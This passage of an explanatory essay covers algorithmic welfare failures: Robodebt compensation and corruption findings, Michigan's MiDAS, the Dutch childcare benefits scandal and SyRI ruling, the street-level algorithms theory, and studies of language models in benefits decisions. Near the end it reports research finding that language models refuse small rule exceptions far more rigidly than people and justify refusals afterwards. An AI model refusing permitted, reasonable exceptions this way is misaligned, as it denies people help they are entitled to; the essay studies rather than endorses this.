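News reports often give other numbers. SBS estimates that 450,000 people were affected, a looser count than Murphy's. It also puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the A$1.763 billion in debts and the two class action settlements, so it seems to include the A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to claim. The figure of 866,857 in the cabinet proposal is the number of planned reviews, not people with debts.

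Some people with unlawful debts had clearly received too much, but the government had not proved it when it billed them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a separate category for people whose debts, once the department recalculated them without relying on averages alone, were at least as large as the amount they had paid.

### Settlements and sanctions up to December 2026

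In 2021 the government settled the class action for about A$112 million without admitting liability. Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and the lawyers sought to reopen the settlement. In June 2026 Beach set the settlement aside and approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. He also let the claimants add an allegation of misfeasance in public office, a wrong that involves officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. He thought the scheme's lack of a legal basis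 had "certainly" become clear by 2017. The parties settled, so no court tried the allegation, and the government again admitted no liability.

About 125,000 people registered for compensation. The company that funded the litigation wanted A$71.25 million of the money, and Beach allowed it A$35 million, which leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each claimant. Many will receive less, since the lawyers proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid an unlawful debt. Others can ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$20,000 for distress linked to a financial loss, or up to A$50,000 for an injury or psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying the individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

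Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the commission decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter and said there should be an investigation. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four.

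Both had already retired, and the commission referred neither of them to prosecutors. It can compel witnesses to answer questions, but key admissions they made could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial, and it judged that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, was among the four people the anti-corruption commission cleared. The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue his evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice. The anti-corruption commission believed him on a related point, that he had not pressed officials to avoid legislation, and the officials who testified supported him. It also noted that the scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio that year, and thought a minister in his position would naturally have relied on his department's advice. The two bodies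 were answering somewhat different questions, since a minister can fail to find out whether a scheme is legal without being corrupt. The anti-corruption commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration".

### Software, policy or officials

The case against the software is strongest in Michigan. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS had a major fault in importing data, so it often issued accusations based on incomplete information. It is unclear how many of the wrong findings this caused. Findings the computer made alone were also about twice as likely to be reversed as those involving staff. This suggests that human involvement helped, though staff may have handled a different mix of cases. Staff also applied the same rules, including the one that treated a missing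 reply as fraud, and were still wrong 44 percent of the time.

Those rules came from the agency. Lawson's opinion describes a dispute over blame between the agency and two contractors, FAST Enterprises, which configured MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which advised on policy and managed the project. CSG had recommended income spreading when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It had also urged the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive. But it wanted an examiner to review the computer's proposed decisions and the questionnaire to explain the accusation more clearly. The agency's new form left out the explanation, and MiDAS issued findings without review. Lawson let the case against both contractors continue because a company that builds or manages such a system may share responsibility for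 it even if its client chose the rules.

In Australia the software did what the department wanted. A clerk following the same policy with a calculator would have sent the woman in the example the same bill for A$5,850. Automation increased the number of people who could get such a bill, since a department that had to investigate every discrepancy by hand could hardly have planned 866,857 reviews. This made the policy and the software hard to separate. Officials expected to save about A$1 billion, and those savings depended on cheap checks that left claimants to establish the facts.

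The argument for blaming individuals is that Robodebt might never have started if Withnell had told the truth, and might have ended in 2017 if Wilson had. The anti-corruption commission thought cabinet would very probably not have approved the scheme, at least without new legislation, if anyone had first obtained competent independent legal advice. But it also attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior and his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law. Michigan made very similar mistakes, including the averaging, without any comparable finding of deception. Dishonesty probably explains more about how long Robodebt lasted than about why it produced false debts.

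The main cause in both places was a policy of treating an average as evidence and a missing reply as proof. The policy was unlawful, but that was only part of the problem. If the Australian parliament had authorised averaging for past years, the woman in the example would have legally owed A$5,850, even though she had followed every rule in force when she claimed. Hayek wanted people to be able to know the rules in advance so that they would not face demands like this.

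Citron proposed testing software before launch on invented cases with known answers. This would have quickly exposed the mistake if someone outside the project had worked out the answers from the law. But the software would have passed if the project team had produced the answers by dividing annual income by 26.

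## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the SyRI judgment

Michigan and Australia billed people on poor evidence of what they had earned. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, often had good evidence that a parent had made a mistake, such as leaving a signature off a contract, but demanded back a year or more of childcare benefit because of it. It also falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. An algorithm helped choose which parents to investigate, but the law, and how officials and judges interpreted it, determined the size of the debts.

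### Paid in advance, reclaimed in full

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the benefit works. Parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96 percent for low-income families. The state pays the money in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so a parent whose income or childcare hours change may have to repay some of it.

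Parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. If they paid their share late or incompletely, or a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. Suppose a mother on a low income has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The tax authority pays €11,520 and she owes the other €480, but she can only prove that she paid €300. Because she is €180 short, she has to repay the full €11,520. A well-paid father who makes the same mistake with the same bill repays about €4,000, because he received less.

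Few people on a low income could repay €11,520 except in instalments. The tax authority refused instalments to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, without investigating their intentions. Once officials had categorised a parent as a fraudster, they applied this label by default if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. According to Amnesty International, they used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for repayment plans faster. The mother in the example exceeds both limits because childcare is expensive and she earns little.

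Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. The tax authority asked them for more evidence but would not say what was missing. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and some parents fell ill or divorced under the strain.

### The risk classification model

In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to decide which applications and renewals an official should check. Its developers built it from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored every new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. It could also adjust itself to new results without a programmer changing it.

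The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and immediately suspended the parents' payments, before anyone had found a mistake. It did not tell the official why an application had scored so highly. She could ask the parents for evidence, and could label them fraudsters however small the error.

The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, and inaccurate applications are much more common than fraudulent ones. An official who knew only that the model had selected a file might easily have taken a missing signature as confirmation of fraud.

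One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The difference is hard to see, even if the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country legally. But it could have checked their residence status directly, without raising the score of every foreigner who plainly qualified.

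The number of people investigated because of this factor depends on how many points it carried compared with the others. In January 2021 the cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated. That admission covers selections made by officials as well as by the model, and the two are hard to separate. If officials had already been checking foreigners more closely, the model could have learned to select them more often too, as in the circle that Lipsky described in policing.

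### Searches by nationality and the blacklist

Officials also used nationality outside the risk model. When they received a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They found people by searching the database for a nationality and got the results in a spreadsheet. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The Dutch data protection authority described the searches and the risk model in a July 2020 report.

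The tax authority also kept a blacklist, a database of suspected fraudsters known by its Dutch initials, FSV. It held the names of about 270,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefit. It was separate from the risk model and did not calculate anything. Staff could add someone based on an unproven tip, and most people on the list did not know they were on it, so they could not ask for a correction. An entry could lead the tax authority to refuse a repayment plan or debt relief years later. The tax authority shut the blacklist down in February 2020.

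The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist, though both payments went from one part of the state to another.

### Fraud politics and the courts

Dutch politicians had worried about benefit fraud since the 1980s, and from 2011 the government took an increasingly harsh approach to childcare benefit. The national ombudsman objected in 2013 that there was less fraud than the government claimed. He pointed out that fraud in the basic state pension was 0.0001 percent of the money paid. That figure is weak evidence about childcare benefit, which depends on incomes and hours that keep changing and are easier to misreport than the age on which a pension largely depends.

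The tax authority had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud paid for themselves. This gave its staff a strong incentive to find small mistakes that made a whole year's benefit repayable, and no incentive to find that a parent was innocent.

Parents could appeal, as Rosa could, but for years this helped few of them. The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required parents to repay everything, however small their mistake. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax authority could award the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and could reclaim less than the full amount when full repayment would be disproportionate. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the earlier rule had come partly from the judges' own interpretation. They later acknowledged that they had kept to it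 for too long. Australia's tribunal, by contrast, had often rejected Robodebt's averaging.

Four public bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the ombudsman criticised the tax authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, whose payments it had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority and by 2026 the state secretary in charge of compensation, had written in an internal memo that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

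### How much the algorithm explains

In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the same month prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In February 2024, the report of a second, broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law*, reached similar conclusions about government, parliament and the courts, and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

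These findings support the argument that blaming the algorithm hides people's choices. If the tax authority had picked applications at random, the parents affected would still have had to repay a whole year's benefit over a €180 shortfall. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what each parent had been overpaid, most would have faced a manageable bill. Officials did not need a risk score to stop payments to the 232 families.

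The model had more influence on who got into trouble. If two parents had made the same mistake, an official was more likely to look for it in the foreign parent's case, which is unfair even though the mistake was real. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. People chose to include citizenship in the model and decided that officials did not need to know the reasons for a score.

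After the scandal, many Dutch scholars called for the law to be applied in a more individual and humane way. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, calls this unrealistic because making exceptions on a large scale conflicts with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. But the worst of the childcare debts could have been avoided without exceptions, by an equally uniform rule that reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had not paid, instead of taking away all of it. Under that rule, the mother in the example would have repaid about €173. Most of the harm came from a bad general rule, though discretion would still have helped parents whose circumstances no rule foresaw.

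### SyRI

The tax authority scored people who applied for benefits it administered. The Dutch social affairs ministry ran a broader system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), which linked records from many parts of government to look for possible fraud.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, describes the system's origins and workings. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' living arrangements with their water consumption. Very low use may indicate that someone lives elsewhere, and high use that they have an unreported partner. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved this kind of work into an environment they called the "black box", which they used until 2010.

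Under the later SyRI legislation, two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate or the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and pensions, could ask the minister to run an analysis. They handed over records about people, including their work, taxes, property, housing, fines and civic integration courses. Software linked the records without showing names and looked for patterns that suggested fraud. If it found an increased risk, the minister sent the participating bodies a risk report that identified the person as worth investigating. The police and prosecutors could also request these reports.

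A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and a public body could use it for no more than two years. But nobody told the person it concerned. People could ask whether a register contained a report on them, though this was of limited use to anyone with no reason to suspect one.

Officials used SyRI or its predecessors in 22 anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014. Of the 21 they completed, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods. The minister said such projects were also meant to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoided asking for it. Once SyRI had its own legislation, four local authorities used it, including in two areas of Rotterdam, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). OpenGlobalRights reports that Parliament had passed the legislation with no meaningful debate and that several legislators later had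 trouble remembering their part in it.

### Why the court struck it down

A group of civil rights organisations, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with private life, but the law also had to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

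The plaintiffs described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that might involve deep learning, a technique whose results are hard to explain. The state said it was much simpler, but would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not tell which description was right. They held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

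Secrecy also made it impossible to check for bias. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, describes a substantial risk of discrimination by ethnicity and social class, because officials used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. Two people with identical records could face different treatment because only one lived in such a neighbourhood. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the threat to the poorest people and called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

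The Dutch state lost because it kept SyRI's model secret and nobody could examine it. The court did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. Idaho, by contrast, had to reveal its budget formula in court. Placing the burden of proof on the Dutch government was sensible, since only it had the information needed to show that the intrusion was justified.

The government did not appeal. The judgment did not ban risk models in general, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam had their own fraud models, which outsiders later examined. The judgment also did not help the parents with childcare debts, whose cases did not involve the SyRI legislation.

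### Compensation up to December 2026

The government began compensating parents in late 2019 and set up a temporary organisation for this in February 2020. That April the responsible state secretary said the work would last until at least the end of 2021, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received the money.

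By the start of 2026, the government had nearly finished the main assessments and the applications for help with debts, according to a letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns parents entitled to more than the standard amount, for example because the affair damaged their health. They can apply through a government desk or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. The government wanted them all to have an offer by the end of 2027. But Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675. By October the government was expected to miss its target. Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about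 €200 million, and that some parents were already claiming penalty payments because their cases were taking too long (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, which draw on internal emails, memos and seven sources closely involved in assessing the parents. Each parent received €30,000 or more, so the total would be at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims took longer as a result.

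The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. That is a fair objection to the exact number, which insiders estimated. The government does not plan to reassess every file or to ask for any of the money back, and the parents concerned can still apply for additional damages.

Some overpayment was probably unavoidable. A strict test would have required people to prove their case again to a government that had already refused to believe them, and many would have struggled to find the documents after so long. By using a lenient test, the government paid the real victims sooner at first, but it also let other people into the queue for additional damages, where the victims with the greatest losses are now waiting.

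### Children taken into care

The authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care. The government's letter to parliament, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), describes how state interventions in these families accumulated, starting with the wrongful debts. The figure does not show how many of the children would otherwise have stayed at home, because poor families are more likely to come into contact with child protection services anyway. But a family that loses its income or home because of a false debt is less able to look after a child.

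The government plans to apologise to these children, many of them now young adults, in January 2027. It announced the apology more than a year before setting the date, and worked out its form with the national youth council. It has also agreed to re-examine care decisions when parents or children ask, starting with a limited number of files. These reviews could allow some children to return home. A support desk for the families will take new requests until 31 December 2026 and is due to close in April 2028, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

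### An algorithm for offering help

Childcare benefit is still paid in advance, so parents can still end up with large debts. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, now uses an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents at risk of this, and offers them help, which they can decline. A guide contacts them, explains why they owe money and how to avoid owing more, and can correct their details if they agree. The guide can also help them get more time to pay or apply for a repayment plan.

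Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025) describes how the agency's algorithm changed. The agency introduced a predictive model in 2020, soon suspended it because it lacked privacy safeguards, and restarted it in 2021. An evaluation then found that guides were offering help to parents who could easily afford to repay. In 2022 the agency replaced the model with a simple search that ranks parents by how many outstanding childcare debts they have and takes account of their ability to pay. The search does not predict anything or learn from data, and it does not directly use characteristics such as nationality.

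The agency had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and 1,841 had completed the programme by June 2024. Guides made 1,086 corrections, which lowered the amount owed in 536 cases and raised it in 296. The guides estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their contacts with parents came from the algorithm. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that the algorithm had great added value because it found parents whom the agency would otherwise have missed. Without a comparison group, it is not possible to tell from these figures how many parents the algorithm kept out of serious debt.

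The auditors also found serious faults. The agency had no up-to-date assessment of the privacy risks, which EU data protection law required. It did not test whether the algorithm indirectly favoured some groups, which could make certain parents less likely to be offered help. It also had poor control over who could get into the system or change it.

The auditors' most troubling finding was that they could not rule out that an offer of help might lead to a fraud investigation. Guides work in the agency's supervision teams and often also have enforcement duties. They store their notes of conversations with parents in a system that fraud staff can read. The system also records when a parent refuses a correction that a guide proposes. A parent who knew this might reasonably turn the help down. Otherwise, she might give a guide evidence for a case against her without realising it.

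The auditors expected the minister to reduce these risks during 2025. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that the agency was still using the algorithm despite serious flaws. It also reported that the agency had not entered the algorithm in the public register, so people could not check how it worked. The agency had earlier told the auditors that improving the algorithm was not a top priority, partly because it was meant to help people and partly because the agency wanted to develop a new predictive algorithm.

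## The theory of street-level algorithms and the arrival of language models, from 2019

The Dutch tax authority's risk model scored parents on a few dozen factors and could take nothing else into account. An official who opened the same file could at least notice something unexpected and ask whether it mattered. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), computer scientists at Stanford University, built a theory on this difference in *Street–Level Algorithms* and coined the term "street-level algorithm".

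### Refining a rule while applying it

The theory starts from the observation that no policy covers every case. In 2008 mothers protested because Facebook had acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and the company changed its ban on nudity to allow such pictures. The new rule did not settle what to do about photographs in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast, so Facebook's moderators had to decide.

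The moderators discussed what the rule was for and worked out where its limit should lie before deciding. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this reflexivity, and they think good officials do it routinely when they face a new kind of case.

Facebook later detected nudity with a classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples how to sort things into categories. Training fixes a boundary between the pictures it will remove and those it will leave alone. When a picture is unlike any of the examples, the software still puts it on one side or the other, often with high confidence. The boundary moves only if somebody notices a mistake and engineers retrain the software on corrected examples.

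An official who meets a new case refines the rule before deciding. With a classifier, the decision comes first and engineers refine the boundary afterwards, so the refinement has no effect until halfway through the next loop, when a similar case arrives. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this a "loop-and-a-half" delay. Before that similar case arrives, the software may have made hundreds of thousands of other decisions. The person whose case exposed the mistake has already suffered from it, and in some systems nobody feeds corrections back at all.

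Their examples come from outside the welfare state. YouTube's software cut off the advertising income from videos by transgender people because it classified the videos as sexually explicit. When some creators removed the word "transgender" from a title and changed nothing else, the income came back. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that the software had been trained on data from a time when few people discussed being transgender in public. On websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid for small tasks, software may reject an answer because it differs from the usual one, and the worker then earns nothing. A factory foreman could look at unusual work and judge whether it was careless or exceptionally good.

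### Why a larger dataset may not help

Their third example is software that advises American judges on bail by predicting whether a defendant will return to court. They stress rare combinations of traits. If six unrelated traits each occur in one person in ten, only one person in a million has all six. A dataset of 10,000 people will almost certainly include nobody like that, and a dataset of a million will include about one.

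A rare combination of traits does not by itself make a prediction wrong. If each trait raises or lowers the risk by about the same amount whatever the other traits are, the software can add up the effects, even for a combination missing from its training data. Predictions can go wrong when one trait's effect on the risk depends on the others.

Suppose Rosa's agency trains a classifier on 10,000 past decisions about who lives "as a couple". In January her son has an operation. Rosa leaves for the school kitchen at six every morning, so the boy's father, Daniel, sleeps on her sofa every night for two months, while keeping his own flat. In nearly all the past cases where a child's father stayed every night, he was the mother's partner, so the classifier classifies Rosa as living in a couple with 97 percent confidence, and the agency stops her supplement.

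A good officer would ask why the rule excludes couples, which is presumably because they share their income and housing costs. Daniel is still paying rent elsewhere, so the officer would record Rosa as single, and could use the same reasoning the next time a parent moved in to nurse a child. If Rosa instead has to appeal and wins after five months, the agency can add her corrected case to the training data. But it will be one example among 10,001 and will probably not move the boundary enough to help the next family, so the real delay may be much longer than a loop and a half.

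Alkhatib and Bernstein share critics' common demand that such software be fair, accountable and transparent, but argue that meeting it would not solve the problem. Even if the agency made sure that its classifier was wrong equally often about every ethnic group, and published every factor and its weight, the classifier would still classify Rosa as part of a couple. Publication would help her find out why, but only after her payments had stopped.

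### Appeals, compensation and similar cases

Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend that agencies send a case to an official whenever the classifier is unsure, but this would not catch Rosa's case, because the classifier was 97 percent sure. They therefore put most of their hope in correcting mistakes afterwards. They want people to be able to appeal to someone with no stake in the original decision, which rules out the official, developer or model that made it. They also suggest a fixed procedure for compensating people for harms such as lost income, and a plain-language account of people's rights.

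Their most original proposal is to show people the similar cases behind a decision. Many classifiers represent each case as a point in a mathematical space and treat nearby points alike. The agency could show Rosa the anonymised cases of the few past claimants nearest to her. If the fathers in those cases had all given up their own homes, she could point out that Daniel has not.

This would mainly help people who can make such an argument, and many of the disabled people in Idaho's care programme could not prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Details of other people's cases may also be too sensitive to share, as Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge. And the idea does not suit a rule engine, which compares a claim with a rule, not with other claims.

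Someone refused by a rule engine needs to know the rule and the facts the agency used. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a ruling about a man in San Diego County whose food benefits the county proposed to stop in 2020. The county's notice told him that his monthly gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. A state database showed that he had been approved for $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks, so he had a figure and a limit to check. Within a week, he asked for a hearing. He kept his benefits while he waited, but he lost the case.

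That man's hearing came before the county stopped his benefits, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires. A hearing at that stage may be a better remedy than any on Alkhatib and Bernstein's list, because it lets a person reconsider the rule before the software's decision takes effect. The timing matters more in welfare than in their examples. Some of the people who lost income on YouTube asked viewers to pay them through another website, but a welfare claimant usually has no other source of support.

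### Where people still have power

Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory mainly covers software that decides alone. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, object that software rarely decides alone. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly where strict rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them a great deal of power in the factories. Crozier concluded that discretion survives strict rules and becomes concentrated among the people who can deal with whatever the rules fail to predict.

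Pääkkönen and colleagues apply this to algorithms and expect people to have power wherever the system's operation is uncertain. Judges can ignore or criticise a score from bail software because its meaning is uncertain. On crowd-work websites, workers tell each other which employers reject work unfairly and which answers are accepted.

Pääkkönen and colleagues' most relevant case for welfare is Virginia Eubanks's research on housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. One algorithm ranked applicants by need, using their answers to a questionnaire, and another matched them with available homes. No official chose between applicants. But the staff who recorded the answers treated the same applicant differently across agencies, depending on the applicant's attitude and the staff's own views of how the system should work. Similarly, an officer who types "single" into a box has decided the hardest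 part of Rosa's claim, even if software does everything else. An appeal that examined only the software would miss a mistake in that entry. Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having systems record who entered each answer so that analysts can look for differences between staff.

Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an official can soften a rule in one case, but an agency has to redesign its system to soften a rule in its software. A nurse in Arkansas could see that someone needed another hour of care but had no way to add it. Officials who control the inputs can sometimes get round this, as Colorado's did when they entered fictitious data to get the right result. However, a false entry made out of kindness may mislead the next agency that uses the record.

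The asymmetry does not always favour officials. An official who softens a rule helps only the client at her desk, and she can apply it more harshly to the next one. When Colorado's programmers finally corrected the Medicaid rule for women with cancer, the correction applied to all those women.

### Robodebt and the overworked official

The theory explains why software misjudges unusual people, but Robodebt misjudged ordinary ones, because most people who worked while on benefits had irregular earnings. The theory's loop-and-a-half delay also doesn't explain why Robodebt lasted as long as it did. It assumes that somebody wants to correct the mistake once they get feedback, but the government kept averaging incomes despite the tribunal's rulings.

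The theory may also make officials look better than they are, because it compares how software actually works with how officials should work. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials can be corrupt or prejudiced, and mention insurance guidelines that treated racially integrated neighbourhoods as less safe than white ones, but they say little about workload. The judges in Lipsky's book who disposed of most cases in a minute or less had no time to reconsider what a rule was for. South Africa's race classification officials were free to reconsider their criteria, and used that freedom to apply whichever standard suited them.

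The error rate in American benefit decisions also gives little reason to idealise the people who make them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44 percent of food stamp refusals are incorrect. Software may have caused some of these errors, but an office that gets this many routine refusals wrong is unlikely to handle a new kind of case well.

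### What changed after 2019

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that the most advanced AI systems of their day "cannot reflect on the purpose or meaning" of their tasks, which was a fair description of classifiers. They accepted that this might change, and said that to take over an official's role convincingly, a system would have to consider, before deciding, what was new about a case and what its decision might lead to.

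Language models, which learn to read and write from very large amounts of text, can now do much of this. Given Rosa's file and the statute, a current model can explain why the rule probably excludes couples, point out that Daniel is nursing a child and still pays his own rent, and give an answer. It doesn't first need retraining on a similar family, so Rosa's case avoids the loop-and-a-half delay.

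An official would also remember Rosa's case. A language model normally doesn't learn from the claims it processes, so its reasoning about her won't affect the next claim unless someone saves that reasoning and supplies it with later files. An agency could do this, much as courts keep precedents, but it would have to decide which of the model's decisions should become precedents.

It is also possible for a model to write sensible reasons and still apply a rule mechanically. Researchers have begun to test this.

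### Experiments with exceptions

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 language models and 303 Americans ten situations in which someone asked for an exception to a rule. Each situation had six versions, which differed in how far the request broke the rule. In one situation, a welfare counsellor can give immediate food stamps only to families with a gross monthly income of $150 or less, and other families may have to wait up to 45 days. When a family's income was $151, 79.1 percent of the people approved immediate help.

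Across the ten situations, the models usually refused, even when the breach was tiny. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions. They also refused significantly less often than Google's models, the most flexible group, in 48 of them.

Asking for moral reasoning made little difference. In another scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. DiSorbo and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge by the consequences, and it refused to buy the flour on the grounds that overspending might upset the friend. When told to judge by duty or by virtue, it refused again and gave other reasons. In these replies the model gave its answer in the first word and its reasons afterwards, so the reasons may have justified a decision it had already produced.

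Reasoning before answering helped only slightly. When DiSorbo and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o mini work through the rule and the exception first, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Models built to reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, were also rigid.

Further training worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations for a situation, and its average gap fell from 42.6 points to 15.9. The gap was 23.6 points on situations it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on plain yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than training on explanations. The rigidity therefore came at least partly from how companies had trained their models, and another company's model or a later one could behave differently. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and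 developers have since released much more capable ones.

It is less clear that the models were wrong to refuse. The participants were members of the public, who would not have to explain to an auditor why they had ignored an income limit. Nobody told them or the models whether a welfare counsellor had the power to ignore the limit. If she did not, the models' refusal was lawful, although four fifths of the participants chose the kinder answer.

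### Ranking homeless families

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on allocating scarce housing in St. Louis, a decision that leaves more room for judgement than an income limit does. They used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had asked for help with homelessness. A model compared the households two at a time and chose which should get the more intensive help. The researchers combined its choices into a ranking, then repeated the process.

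The same model often produced very different rankings from the same data. Agreement between a model's two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings' agreement with the official vulnerability scores was close to zero.

These results are weak evidence of what a good current model would do. To keep the records private, Pokharel and colleagues used two small models that they could run on their own computers. They instructed each model to name a household for each type of housing and write nothing else, so the study did not test how the models would choose if they reasoned first. The official scores are also an unreliable standard, because they predicted only moderately well which single adults had received intensive housing help and were little better than chance for families and young people.

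A second test used larger models and ten pairs of households from published data. Each model gave stable answers when asked again, but the models disagreed with one another. When Pokharel and colleagues showed them only each household's estimated risk of becoming homeless again, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mostly favoured the household at greater risk, and all the others favoured the one at lower risk. Either policy is defensible, since the first helps the people in most danger and the second helps those most likely to stay housed. But a city that relied on such a model could reverse its housing policy by changing supplier, without anyone deciding to.

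### Language models in benefit offices

The documented uses in benefits work are more modest. In the tools described here, a model answers questions about the rules or drafts text for an official, but does not decide claims.

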